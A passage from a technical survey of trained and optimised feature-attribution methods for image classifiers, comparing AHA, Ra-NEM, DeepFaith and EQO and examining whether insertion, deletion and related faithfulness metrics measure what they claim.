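A small extra term in the loss penalises isolated bright pixels. The gradient passes from the loss through the explained model, which stays fixed, and then through the blended images and the soft ranking to the explainer's weights.

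### Making the training affordable

Ranking all 50,176 pixels of an image this way would need a matrix with 2.5 billion entries. During training, AHA therefore averages the attribution within each square of a grid and ranks the squares instead. The grid has between 7 and 28 squares on each side, so the largest matrix has about 615,000 entries. AHA also evaluates only 16 evenly spaced steps of each curve. Doubling that number barely improved the results.

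The grid is also a safeguard, because an optimiser that controls single pixels can find fine patterns that exploit weaknesses in the explained network. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that an unconstrained optimiser could make the network predict the target class from an all-black image in over 90% of cases. AHA randomly changes the grid's size and position during training so that the explainer can't adapt to one fixed set of squares. Although it trains with a grid, the finished explainer scores every pixel.

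The explainer combines DINOv3, a large pretrained vision network that stays fixed, with a smaller trainable part that turns DINOv3's output into a heatmap for a chosen class. It receives the image and the class but not the internal values of the explained model, so all its information about that model comes from training.

A user can also refine the map for a single image. AHA then takes a few gradient steps on that image, with the same loss but without noise. This requires access to the explained model's gradients and takes longer, but is still much faster than a full search.

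### AHA's results

Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using black, average-colour and blurred baselines. The table gives averages over the three baselines for the class that ViT-B/16 predicted. TIS (Transformer Input Sampling) hides groups of patches inside the transformer and combines the masks according to the target score each one produces, much as RISE does with pixels.

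| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.6 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.17 |

Without refinement, AHA matched MDA on insertion and beat it on deletion, at more than 800 times the speed. With three refinement steps, it had the best score on both tests.

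The advantage was less consistent on other networks. On ViT-B/32, TIS still had a slightly higher insertion score than refined AHA (0.609 against 0.608). On ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, AHA reduced the deletion score from Grad-CAM's 0.275 to 0.174, but its insertion score was lower than Grad-CAM's (0.591 against 0.627), and refinement raised it only to 0.608.

MDA's results also show how much an optimised attribution's score can depend on the details of a test. In Walker and colleagues' tests, MDA scored far better than TIS on insertion, but in the larger comparison TIS beat it with all three baselines, including blur. Walker and colleagues had used high-confidence pictures and blurred each one until the target score fell below 1%, so either difference could explain the reversal.

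### Keeping a random number of features

Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, trains an explainer without blending the images. The insertion score is an average over $k$, the number of features restored, so the explained model's output for one randomly chosen $k$ is an unbiased estimate of the score. Sampling $k$ therefore reduces the compute needed both to run the test and to train on it. The explainer is trained to make the target score as high as possible with its top $k$ features visible, with $k$ varying during training, so there is no need to evaluate the whole curve each time.

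Ra-NEM selects those features with the Gumbel top-$k$ trick. It adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each attribution score and takes the $k$ largest results. This is equivalent to drawing $k$ features one after another without putting any back, where the probability of drawing feature $i$ first is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}.$$

If three features have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities of coming first are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Features with similar scores often swap places, so training compares both orders, while a feature with a much higher score almost always stays ahead. One sort is enough for any $k$. An earlier approach, Learning to Explain, drew the features one at a time, which becomes impractical when $k$ is in the thousands.

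The selection is still a hard one, so Ra-NEM approximates its gradient. When it runs the explained model, each feature is either fully visible or fully hidden. When it calculates the gradient, it pretends that the mask was a smooth S-shaped function, the sigmoid $\sigma$, of the distance between the feature's noisy score and the score at the cut-off:

$$\frac{\partial m_i}{\partial \phi_i} \approx \sigma(z_i)\,[1-\sigma(z_i)], \qquad z_i = \tilde\phi_i - \tilde\phi_{(k)}.$$

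Here $\tilde\phi$ is the score after adding noise, and $\tilde\phi_{(k)}$ is the noisy score at the cut-off. The approximate slope is 0.25 at the cut-off and only about 0.007 at a distance of 5, so training mostly adjusts features that are close to being selected or rejected. With this approximation, called a straight-through gradient, the explained model receives only properly masked inputs, as in the real test, but the gradient is for a slightly different function from the one the program evaluated. Møller and colleagues point out that hard masks also suit text, where a half-visible word has no clear meaning.

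The explainer takes as input the internal values that the explained network computes for the image. Training uses six values of $k$ for each image, spread over the whole range, and fills the hidden pixels with black, blur or noise.

### What Ra-NEM's loss leaves out

Møller and colleagues show that if the best set of $n$ features always lies inside the best set of $n+1$, the order with the best average also contains the best set of every size. They call this property monotonicity. It fails if, for example, feature A adds 0.3 to the target score and features B and C together add 0.6, but only when both are present. The best single feature is then A, which is not in the best pair, B and C.

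They concede that monotonicity is unrealistic for many models, but reply that any method producing a single heatmap assumes it implicitly. This is slightly overstated, because a ranking can have the best average score without being best at every size, and a user who wants one heatmap may accept that compromise. The assumption is necessary only for the stronger claim that the top $k$ features are the best possible $k$.

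A more practical limitation is that Ra-NEM always trains with the top-ranked features visible and the others hidden. Møller and colleagues say that this also covers deletion, because the insertion and deletion curves are complementary when they use the same filler. But their formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked features first, whereas the usual test removes the highest-ranked first. In the three-feature model, Ra-NEM's loss would favour the order 1, 3, 2, which has the worst score on the usual deletion test.

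The results were still good on most of the networks tested, as measured by the insertion score minus the deletion score on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Explained network | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (integrated gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

NEMt, an earlier explainer by some of the same researchers, finds a small sufficient set of pixels but doesn't rank them. Ra-NEM had the highest average over the four networks, 0.494, but came fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues don't report its lead over the runner-up as highly significant for ResNet50 or the ViT, so only its lead on ConvNeXt is well established. They suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes does badly because it predicts an attribution without checking it against the model's output for that image.

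*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of a random $k$ to components inside a language model, such as attention heads and single neurons. Each component gets a soft mask value $\sigma(s_i + c_k)$, where $s_i$ is its learned score and $c_k$ is a constant chosen so that the values add up to $k$. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 and $k = 1$, the mask values are 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14. The method uses neither noise nor a straight-through gradient.

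Their method leads a public benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one remains when only the top-ranked components work normally. The complete model scores 1 by definition, so a score of 5.6 means that the partial models exaggerate the preference several times over rather than reproduce it faithfully. Arora and colleagues recognise that the measure has no upper limit, and add another that counts how often the partial model still prefers the right answer.

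### One objective for ten measures

Guo and colleagues avoid sorting by training their explainer, DeepFaith, on faithfulness correlation. They justify this with their theorem that, under one condition, a single attribution is optimal on all ten of their measures, including deletion and insertion. If that condition held in general, soft rankings would be unnecessary.

The theorem's condition is that one attribution has the highest possible correlation on every collection of hidden sets. The three-feature model can't meet it, because feature 3 would have to score both higher and lower than feature 1. The condition can also fail without duplicated features. Suppose the correlation is Pearson's and hiding more features never raises the target score. Consider the results of hiding nothing, hiding feature $i$, and hiding features $i$ and $j$. Some attribution always predicts these three results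 perfectly, so the condition requires a single attribution that does this for every choice of $i$ and $j$. This is possible only if the drop from hiding both features equals the sum of their separate drops. The same argument extends to larger sets. The condition therefore holds only when each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, and in that case single-feature occlusion already gives the right scores.

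Using rank correlation would weaken the condition, but the three-feature model still doesn't meet it, and rank correlation has no usable gradient. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect DeepFaith to be optimal on a real neural network.

To train DeepFaith's explainer, Guo and colleagues compute attributions with up to 14 existing methods, discard near-duplicates and keep only the attributions that pass a threshold on all ten measures. The explainer first learns to reproduce these, and training then gradually shifts to the correlation objective.

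DeepFaith was compared with other methods on 12 tasks with images, text and tables. It had the best average rank over the ten measures on every task, although it tied for first on both tasks with the news data set AG-News. On ImageNet, its average rank was between 3.3 and 4.4 among 15 methods, where a rank of 1 would mean it was best on all ten measures.

The comparison was also less demanding than the number of methods suggests. For images, Guo and colleagues limited LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, to 10 altered inputs per explanation. Both methods work by fitting a model to many such samples, so they had little chance of performing well with so few.

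An experiment with DeiT, a vision transformer, on ImageNet shows what each part of the training contributed.

| Training objective | Faithfulness correlation | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then correlation | 0.026 | 0.127 | 0.568 |
| Imitation only | 0.022 | 0.185 | 0.501 |
| Correlation only | −0.047 | 0.380 | 0.552 |

Training on correlation alone didn't produce a positive correlation. Guo and colleagues report that this version had trouble early in training and failed to converge. The combined version did best, but its correlation was only 0.026. On a small table of health data, which has far fewer features, it reached 0.788. The objective may be hard to learn for images, where even a large sample covers a tiny fraction of the possible hidden sets.

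### What the explainers cost

Training an explainer moves most of the computation to the period before anyone asks for an explanation.

| Method | Preparation for each explained model | Seconds per attribution |
|---|---|---|
| MDA | None | 13.3 |
| AHA | 4.5 hours on four graphics cards | 0.016 |
| Ra-NEM | 12 to 16 minutes on one graphics card | 0.004 |
| DeepFaith | Attributions from up to 14 methods, followed by training | 0.003 |

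The times come from different computers and networks, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

Schinagl and colleagues calculate that AHA, including its training, takes less time than MDA after about 1,200 maps, and less than TIS after about 14,000. These figures count the 4.5 hours of training once, although it ran on four cards. In card-hours, the thresholds are about four times as high, roughly 4,800 and 56,000 maps. Training an explainer makes sense for a company that explains every decision of one model, but not for a researcher who wants to inspect a few hundred images.

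The training also needs suitable data and access to the explained model's gradients. AHA uses the ImageNet training set, and Ra-NEM uses 10,000 unlabelled images. For ImageNet, DeepFaith applies 14 methods to each of 20,000 images, which produces 280,000 attributions before filtering. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that representative data may not be available for a proprietary model. MDA's search needs only the target score for each altered image, but the method that supplies its starting order needs the network's attention and gradients.

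An explainer becomes out of date when the model it explains changes. Schinagl and colleagues showed this by adding a small white circle to every training picture of sunglasses and training ViT-B/16 a little further. The altered network recognised every picture of sunglasses that had the circle. They explained it with an AHA explainer trained on the original network. In the examples they show, the initial map highlighted ordinary features of the object. The circle, which the network had learned to use as a shortcut, appeared only as they refined the map using the altered network.

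### Results on other measures

A method that optimises deletion and insertion scores should do well on them, so its score on a different test is more informative. Schinagl and colleagues report three kinds of score for ViT-B/16 on the same 5,000 images. ROAD uses a different filler, and neither AHA nor MDA trains on it or searches with it.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | MAS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
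| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 | 0.555 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 | 0.543 |

Higher is better in every column. AHA led on insertion minus deletion, which it optimises, and MDA led on MAS, which it uses to choose the sizes of its scores. On ROAD, AHA's lead over TIS shrank from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA fell behind TIS. The columns aren't on exactly the same scale, but most of the advantage from optimisation seems to have disappeared when the filler changed.

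In another test, Schinagl and colleagues darkened each pixel according to its attribution and measured how much the model's confidence fell. The average drop was 11.2% with TIS, 15.9% with AHA and 12.5% with refined AHA.

Other checks gave more favourable results but are closely related to the training objective. MDA and AHA did well when researchers removed pixels and tracked classification accuracy instead of the target score, but this is nearly the same test. Møller and colleagues measured how much of a picture they had to black out, in order of importance, before the prediction changed. For ConvNeXt, the share was 21.2% with Ra-NEM and 43.8% with RISE. Ra-NEM's attributions also changed little when the team added slight noise to the input, although a stable attribution can be wrong.

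Møller and colleagues also replaced the explained network's weights with random ones. Ra-NEM's new attributions had an average rank correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones, which they take as evidence that the method depends on the model. The test is easy for Ra-NEM to pass, because its explainer takes the network's internal values as input. Randomising the weights scrambles those values, whatever the explainer has learned.

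AHA and MDA also matched human outlines of objects better than most of their competitors. With ViT-B/32, the overlap (IoU) was 0.702 for MDA, 0.667 for AHA and 0.586 for TIS. Walker and colleagues chose MDA's setting for this test based on the scores it produced, which makes its result look better than it should. The outlines show where the object is, but they don't show which parts of the picture the network used. AHA's sharp edges may come partly from DINOv3, which processes the picture independently of the explained model.

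Swapping explainers between networks gives some idea of how much AHA learns about a particular model. Schinagl and colleagues used the explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to explain ViT-B/16. On correctly classified images, insertion minus deletion fell only from 0.715 to 0.650, still higher than the 0.624 that MDA reached by searching with ViT-B/16 itself. They present this as a practical advantage, since a related model may not need a new explainer. It also means an explainer can get most of its score from what the two networks have in common, perhaps little more than the object's location.

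## Does a higher score mean a more faithful explanation?

Training an explainer on insertion and deletion raises those two scores, but AHA lost most of its lead over TIS on ROAD, which uses a different filler. If all the measures tracked the same property, a gain on one would usually appear on the others.

### How well the measures agree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues borrowed the checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) from psychological testing, where a test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking validity would have required the true attributions, so they checked reliability.

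| Question | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Does a measure rank attribution methods in the same order on every image? | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Do different methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image? | Rank correlation between methods |
| Do two measures agree about one method's maps? | Rank correlation between measures |

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 that classified 86% of the test pictures correctly. They explained it with four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using the network. Their measures included AOPC and the correlation between each pixel's attribution score and the drop in the target score when only that pixel changes. They found that the faithfulness scores had high variance, depended on details such as the replacement colour, and could be unreliable for individual maps. They also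 concluded that the measures did not capture the same notion of faithfulness, and that rankings of attribution methods based on them can be untrustworthy.

That last conclusion is too broad if it rests on Krippendorff's alpha, which is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is how much the images disagree about the ranking and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the same ranking on every image, and 0 means random rankings. Suppose method A beats method B on 700 of 1,000 images. Alpha is then only 0.16, although A's overall lead could hardly be luck. A low alpha should worry a doctor who wants to grade the heatmap for one X-ray more than a researcher who compares averages over a large collection. It may not even be a fault in the measure, since a coarse method such as Grad-CAM could really be better on large objects than on small ones.

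Disagreement between measures is harder to explain away, because both score the same maps. But AOPC removes more and more pixels, while the correlation changes one pixel at a time, so redundancy alone can make them disagree, as it did with deletion and insertion in the three-feature model.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found a similar conflict in text. They used four attribution methods to explain a classifier's output for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Single-word occlusion ranked first on sufficiency and LIME ranked last. LIME ranked first and single-word occlusion last on another measure, the share of words that must be removed, in order of importance, to change the predicted class.

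To find out which measures deserve more trust, they defined the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ as

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

This is the probability that $F$ gives attribution $u$ a better score than $v$ when $u$ is more faithful. Nobody has a collection of pairs whose true order is known, so Chan and colleagues estimated this probability by pairing a real method's attribution with a random one for the same text. They prove that if the real attribution is more faithful with probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$.

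They compared six measures on three text collections. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had the highest diagnosticity. With five selection sizes, each needs only six model runs, however long the text is. Two correlation-based measures also did fairly well, but they need about one run per word. The two measures that depend on whether the predicted class changes did worst. One of these scores 1 if removing the top-ranked word changes the class and 0 otherwise, so a good attribution and a random one must often tie at 0.

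The error bound applies only to the kind of pair in the test, such as LIME and random numbers. Developers seldom have to choose between those, and a measure that passes the test might still rank LIME and integrated gradients wrongly. The test also favours measures that remove words, because LIME and single-word occlusion produce their scores by removing words.

The result also did not hold when Zhao and Aletras repeated the test with five attribution methods, four data sets and normalised versions of the two winning measures. Both measures did worse than chance. Part of the drop may come from ties, which count as failures and can occur because the normalised versions treat any rise in the target score as no change. The success rates also varied with the attribution method. DeepLIFT had the highest rate of the five (0.561) when comprehensiveness was calculated by partially hiding words, but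 the second lowest (0.372) when the words were removed completely.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in sentences and uses edited models instead of random explanations.

### Disagreement without any measurement error

The three-feature model showed that measures can give conflicting results even when the model is fully known. Shanklin and colleagues give an example where infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict, using a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the target score. The table gives their three attributions and the results, rescaled so that the full input scores 1. Here, infidelity is measured by hiding one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness are measured using the top two features.

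| Attribution (features 1 to 4) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each attribution scores best on one measure, so any two measures rank their two best-scoring attributions in opposite orders. The attribution at the top predicts every single-feature drop exactly. But the two features it ranks highest, 1 and 2, give a target score of only 0.05 when the others are absent, so its sufficiency is very poor. This one constructed model proves that such reversals can happen, but not that they are common.

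Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why measures disagree. Researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, measure one agreed quantity with different errors, or fill in a shared but incomplete concept in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third. All the measures they examine test an explanation's claim about the model, but the measures differ partly in which claim they test. Better statistics can't settle which interpretation of the explanation is right. For example, if a reader takes the top features to be the ones the output depends on, even a perfectly reliable measure of sufficiency doesn't test that claim.

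They may be too quick to rule out rival concepts of faithfulness. Their framework admits only measures that compare the model's outputs on different inputs, so those measures were bound to share a standard of accuracy. They mention another possible standard, on which an explanation is faithful if the model's internal computation passes through it. The work on optimised insertion scores described below uses a similar standard.

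### Choosing a measure for a credit refusal

If the general concept doesn't determine the measure, the reasons for choosing one have to come from the setting. Shanklin and colleagues work through one example, the notice of reasons that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for writing these notices. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of someone the bank would approve. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

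This procedure doesn't mention faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that it ranks notices of a fixed length exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would:

$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x) - s(x \setminus D),\; \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of default, $N$ is the set of $k$ factors named in the notice, and $D$ is a random group of factors whose values are replaced with those of the approved profile. Very small and very large groups get more weight. A notice scores well if predicted risk tends to fall further when more of its named factors are replaced. A bank that adopts the procedure therefore chooses a measure of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues ask whether the setting justifies two parts of that choice.

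The approved profile serves as the baseline, and the setting favours one close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it is meant to help applicants see where they fell short. One example in the official interpretation of the regulation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows a profile close to the cut-off, but Nair and colleagues illustrate the procedure with one at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

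The setting gives less guidance about factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own.

| Factor | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone improves | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
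| High use of existing credit | 4 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | **3** |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | **2.5** |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the applicant were 3.5 above the cut-off, they could win approval by correcting the credit-use entry alone, but not by correcting the late payments alone. If the bank had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

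Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a general solution either. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero, like the duplicates in the three-feature model. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave this choice open, along with whether correlation is the right way to combine the comparisons. Their case supports a modest version of their view, in which the setting rules out some baselines but doesn't determine which of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency is best. A lender also has an interest in the outcome, so someone else needs to check its reasons for choosing a measure.

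### Optimising insertion without restrictions

The credit example assumes that nobody has tuned the explanation to the measure. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* investigates what happens when an optimiser has almost complete freedom to raise the insertion score. Its method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), optimises five soft masks for each photograph, which keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. A mask value of 1 shows the original pixel, 0 shows the baseline, and values in between blend them. If $q$ is the share of the image to hide, $\alpha_q$ is the mask, $r$ is the baseline and $d$ is the number of pixels, EQO minimises

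$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha_q) = -f\big(\alpha_q \odot x + (1-\alpha_q)\odot r\big) + \beta\,\Big|\sum_{p}\alpha_q[p] - (1-q)\,d\Big|.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term rewards a high target score (EQO uses the logit), and the second keeps the visible share close to its target.

EQO optimises the 10% mask first and then only adds to it, so everything visible in one mask stays visible in the next larger one. The attribution is the average of the five masks. A pixel that is fully visible from the 10% mask onwards scores 1, while one that appears only in the 90% mask scores 0.2. The averaged scores give a single ranking, which the researchers grade with the ordinary insertion test.

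They compared EQO with eleven existing methods on 3,000 ImageNet pictures for each network. Each table cell gives the result for VGG16 and then for ResNet50. The last column is the ablation ratio, explained below.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Ablation ratio (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453, 0.563 | 0.102, 0.139 | 0.388, 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431, 0.480 | 0.103, 0.125 | 0.357, 0.382 |
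| Integrated gradients | 0.098, 0.154 | 0.039, 0.065 | 0.357, 0.335 |
| EQO | 0.729, 0.849 | 0.185, 0.207 | 0.793, 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict version | 0.512, 0.590 | 0.117, 0.121 | 0.360, 0.422 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, looser version | 0.566, 0.626 | 0.081, 0.093 | 0.423, 0.458 |

EQO had the highest insertion score on both networks and the worst deletion score, while integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Someone who used only one of these scores would therefore choose the method that did worst on the other.

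EQO's maps also looked oddly fragmented. In a sample of 100 images, the largest connected piece of the top-ranked 20% of pixels contained only 2.4% of those pixels on average.

### Predictions from a black image

To test whether such fragments could create evidence of their own, the researchers ran EQO on a completely black picture. They targeted each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in turn, except the one the network already predicted for that picture. An attempt succeeded if the target class became the network's top prediction.

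EQO succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of the classes on six networks. The masks could only blend black with a plain baseline, so the picture never contained an object, and the evidence for "horse" or "sunglasses" came from the mask's own pattern. Mask shapes also leak information in ordinary occlusion tests, but to a lesser degree.

The result shows that an attribution optimiser can raise the target score without finding anything in the picture that the network recognises. It doesn't prove that EQO draws such patterns on real photographs, where it could use the object instead. AHA's shifting grid gives it less freedom to raise the score this way, but the comparison didn't include AHA, MDA or Ra-NEM.

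### Whether the same parts of the network are at work

For real photographs, the researchers asked whether an altered image gets its high score in the same way as the original. Each channel in an image network's layers responds to a particular kind of pattern. The researchers tested the channels in the last feature block, just before the final classification stage.

1. Run the network on the original photograph and find the channel whose removal lowers the target probability most. Set it to zero.
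2. Keep removing channels in this way until the probability falls below half its original value. These channels are the ones that supported the original prediction.
3. Repeat the insertion test with those channels still set to zero.

The ablation ratio is the insertion score from the last step divided by the ordinary insertion score:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score without the supporting channels}}{\text{ordinary insertion score}}.$$

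The choice of channels doesn't depend on the attribution, so the test is the same for every method on a given image. Removing the same number of random channels from VGG16 gave ratios of about 0.995, so the damage comes from losing the chosen channels in particular.

Without the supporting channels, EQO kept an average of 79% of its insertion score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50. The other methods in the main comparison, which left out three with low insertion scores, kept between 35.7% and 45.8%. Multiplying EQO's average insertion scores by the average share kept gives about 0.58 and 0.70, higher than any other method in the table scored with the network intact. The researchers call this pathway rerouting, because the altered image seems to reach the same class by a different route through the network.

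A high ratio could also arise because EQO keeps pushing up the logit even when the probability is already close to 1. With such a high logit, the prediction might survive losing the supporting channels even if it relied on them as heavily as the original did. The researchers also compared the internal values using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern. In VGG16's last feature block, the values for EQO's altered images had a similarity of 0.344 to those for the originals, against 0.561 for RISE and 0.640 for Grad-CAM++. That supports rerouting, but integrated gradients had an even lower similarity (0.260) and an ordinary ablation ratio. The researchers therefore diagnose rerouting from the combination of a high insertion score, unfamiliar internal values, a high ratio and success on the black image.

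Optimisation alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Extremal Perturbation, an older method that also optimises masks but restricts their form, had ratios of 0.368 and 0.408.

### Keeping the optimiser close to the original computation

The same paper proposes a remedy, ClipGrad, which changes how EQO's gradient passes back through the network but doesn't change the network itself. At each layer, ClipGrad compares every internal value for the altered image with its value for the original photograph. If the next update would move the two further apart, ClipGrad sets that part of the gradient to zero. For example, if a value was 2.0 for the original and is now 2.5, the optimiser still gets a gradient for lowering it but none for raising it.

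This strict version is called Value Matching. A looser version, Inactivated Binary Matching, only stops the optimiser from switching on units that were inactive for the original photograph.

Both versions brought the ablation ratio down to about the level of existing methods and cut success on the black image to 0.4% or less on the networks tested. They also improved the deletion score, although neither trains on it. The strict version took 1.58 seconds per map, compared with 6.34 seconds for RISE on the same graphics card.

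In return, ClipGrad lost most of EQO's lead over the best existing insertion scores, which were 0.487 on VGG16 and 0.566 on ResNet50. The looser version kept about a third of that lead on VGG16 and a fifth on ResNet50, while the strict version kept about a tenth on each. The lost part may not all have come from rerouting, because a constraint on every layer could also block some legitimate improvements.

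A third version, which only stops values from falling below their original level, shows why one check isn't enough. Its ablation ratio on VGG16 was 0.424, close to those of the existing methods, but it produced the requested class from the black image 95.2% of the time.

### How far the ablation ratio can be trusted

The ratio depends heavily on how the researchers choose and remove channels. Across three layers and three stopping points on VGG16, Grad-CAM's ratio ranged from 0.246 to 0.607. EQO had the highest ratio in all nine combinations, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. Setting a channel to zero can also put the network in a state it wouldn't normally reach. When the researchers replaced channels with their average values instead, some ratios rose above 1 and were hard to interpret.

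The test separates methods poorly on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, where it removes image patches instead of channels. EQO had a ratio of 0.453, while two ordinary attribution methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, had higher ratios of 0.467 and 0.462. The black-image test gave a much clearer result on the same model, with a success rate of 99.5% for EQO alone and 0.1% for EQO with the strict version of ClipGrad.

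The researchers found the exploit with black, blurred and single-colour baselines. They didn't test realistic infilling or ROAD's filler, either of which might leave less room for rerouting. They also acknowledge that every insertion step changes the network's internal values, and that no threshold separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. The ratio can therefore help compare methods, but it can't prove that an attribution is faithful. There is also no obvious reason why a future optimiser couldn't exploit the ratio.

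### Do better deletion scores help people?

Even a sound measure of faithfulness might not identify the explanations that people find useful. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant studied a few pictures together with a classifier's predictions, then tried to predict its output for new pictures. Some saw heatmaps while learning, but nobody saw them during the test, so a heatmap couldn't reveal the answer. A control group saw heatmaps that highlighted eye-catching parts of the picture and did not depend on the classifier.

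The utility of an attribution method is the accuracy of people who learned with its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of people who learned without heatmaps, combined over three rounds. A value above 1 means the heatmaps helped. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
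| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the husky task, the classifier relied on the background, and Grad-CAM helped most. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies but among the most useful in the leaf task. No method helped in the fox task, where the classifier often confused the two kinds of fox.

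Colin and colleagues then compared these results with the methods' deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. In the husky and leaf tasks, where heatmaps could help, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

They suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows which regions the classifier used but not which properties of those regions mattered. Someone who learns that the ears matter may still not know what about the ears separates the two species. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked similar in both classes. But the six methods share only three tasks, and all the fox results have high similarity, so much of this pattern could come from other differences between the tasks.

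There are two possible reasons why deletion scores didn't predict usefulness, and this experiment can't distinguish between them. Deletion may be a poor measure of faithfulness, in which case a better measure might predict usefulness. Or the deletion scores may be accurate, but people may fail to learn from faithful heatmaps that are too complicated or leave out information they need. The participants were mostly laypeople with 15 training pictures each, and a developer with more time might learn more from the same heatmaps.

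## Can a model be trained so that its attributions are faithful?

The optimisers described so far leave the explained model alone and look for a better attribution. A developer who controls the model can instead adjust its weights until an existing attribution method, such as Grad-CAM or LIME, gives better results. Training then minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(\phi(x,\theta)\big).$$

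Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises a poor attribution $\phi$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An attribution may count as poor because it disagrees with an expert or does badly on an occlusion test. The second term can fall because the model now uses different features and the attribution shows this correctly, or because the attribution has changed while the model still uses the same features.

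### The derivative of a derivative

A gradient attribution is already a derivative, the slope of the target score with respect to each input value. To train on it, the program also has to know how that slope would change if each weight changed, which is a second derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial \theta_j\,\partial x_i}.$$

An ordinary training step runs the model forward once and backward once. With a gradient penalty, the program runs the model forward, runs backward to the input to get the attribution, and then runs backward again through both of those calculations. Each step takes longer and keeps more intermediate values in memory.

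Many networks are piecewise linear because their units are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, such a network's logit is a linear function of the input, so its second derivative with respect to the input alone is zero. The mixed derivative in the formula is usually not zero, because the slope of each piece depends on the weights.

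We can write the three-feature model with one ReLU unit to see what this kind of training can adjust:

$$f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6(x_1+x_2) + 0.1x_3 - v\max\big(0,\; w(x_1+x_2) - b\big),$$

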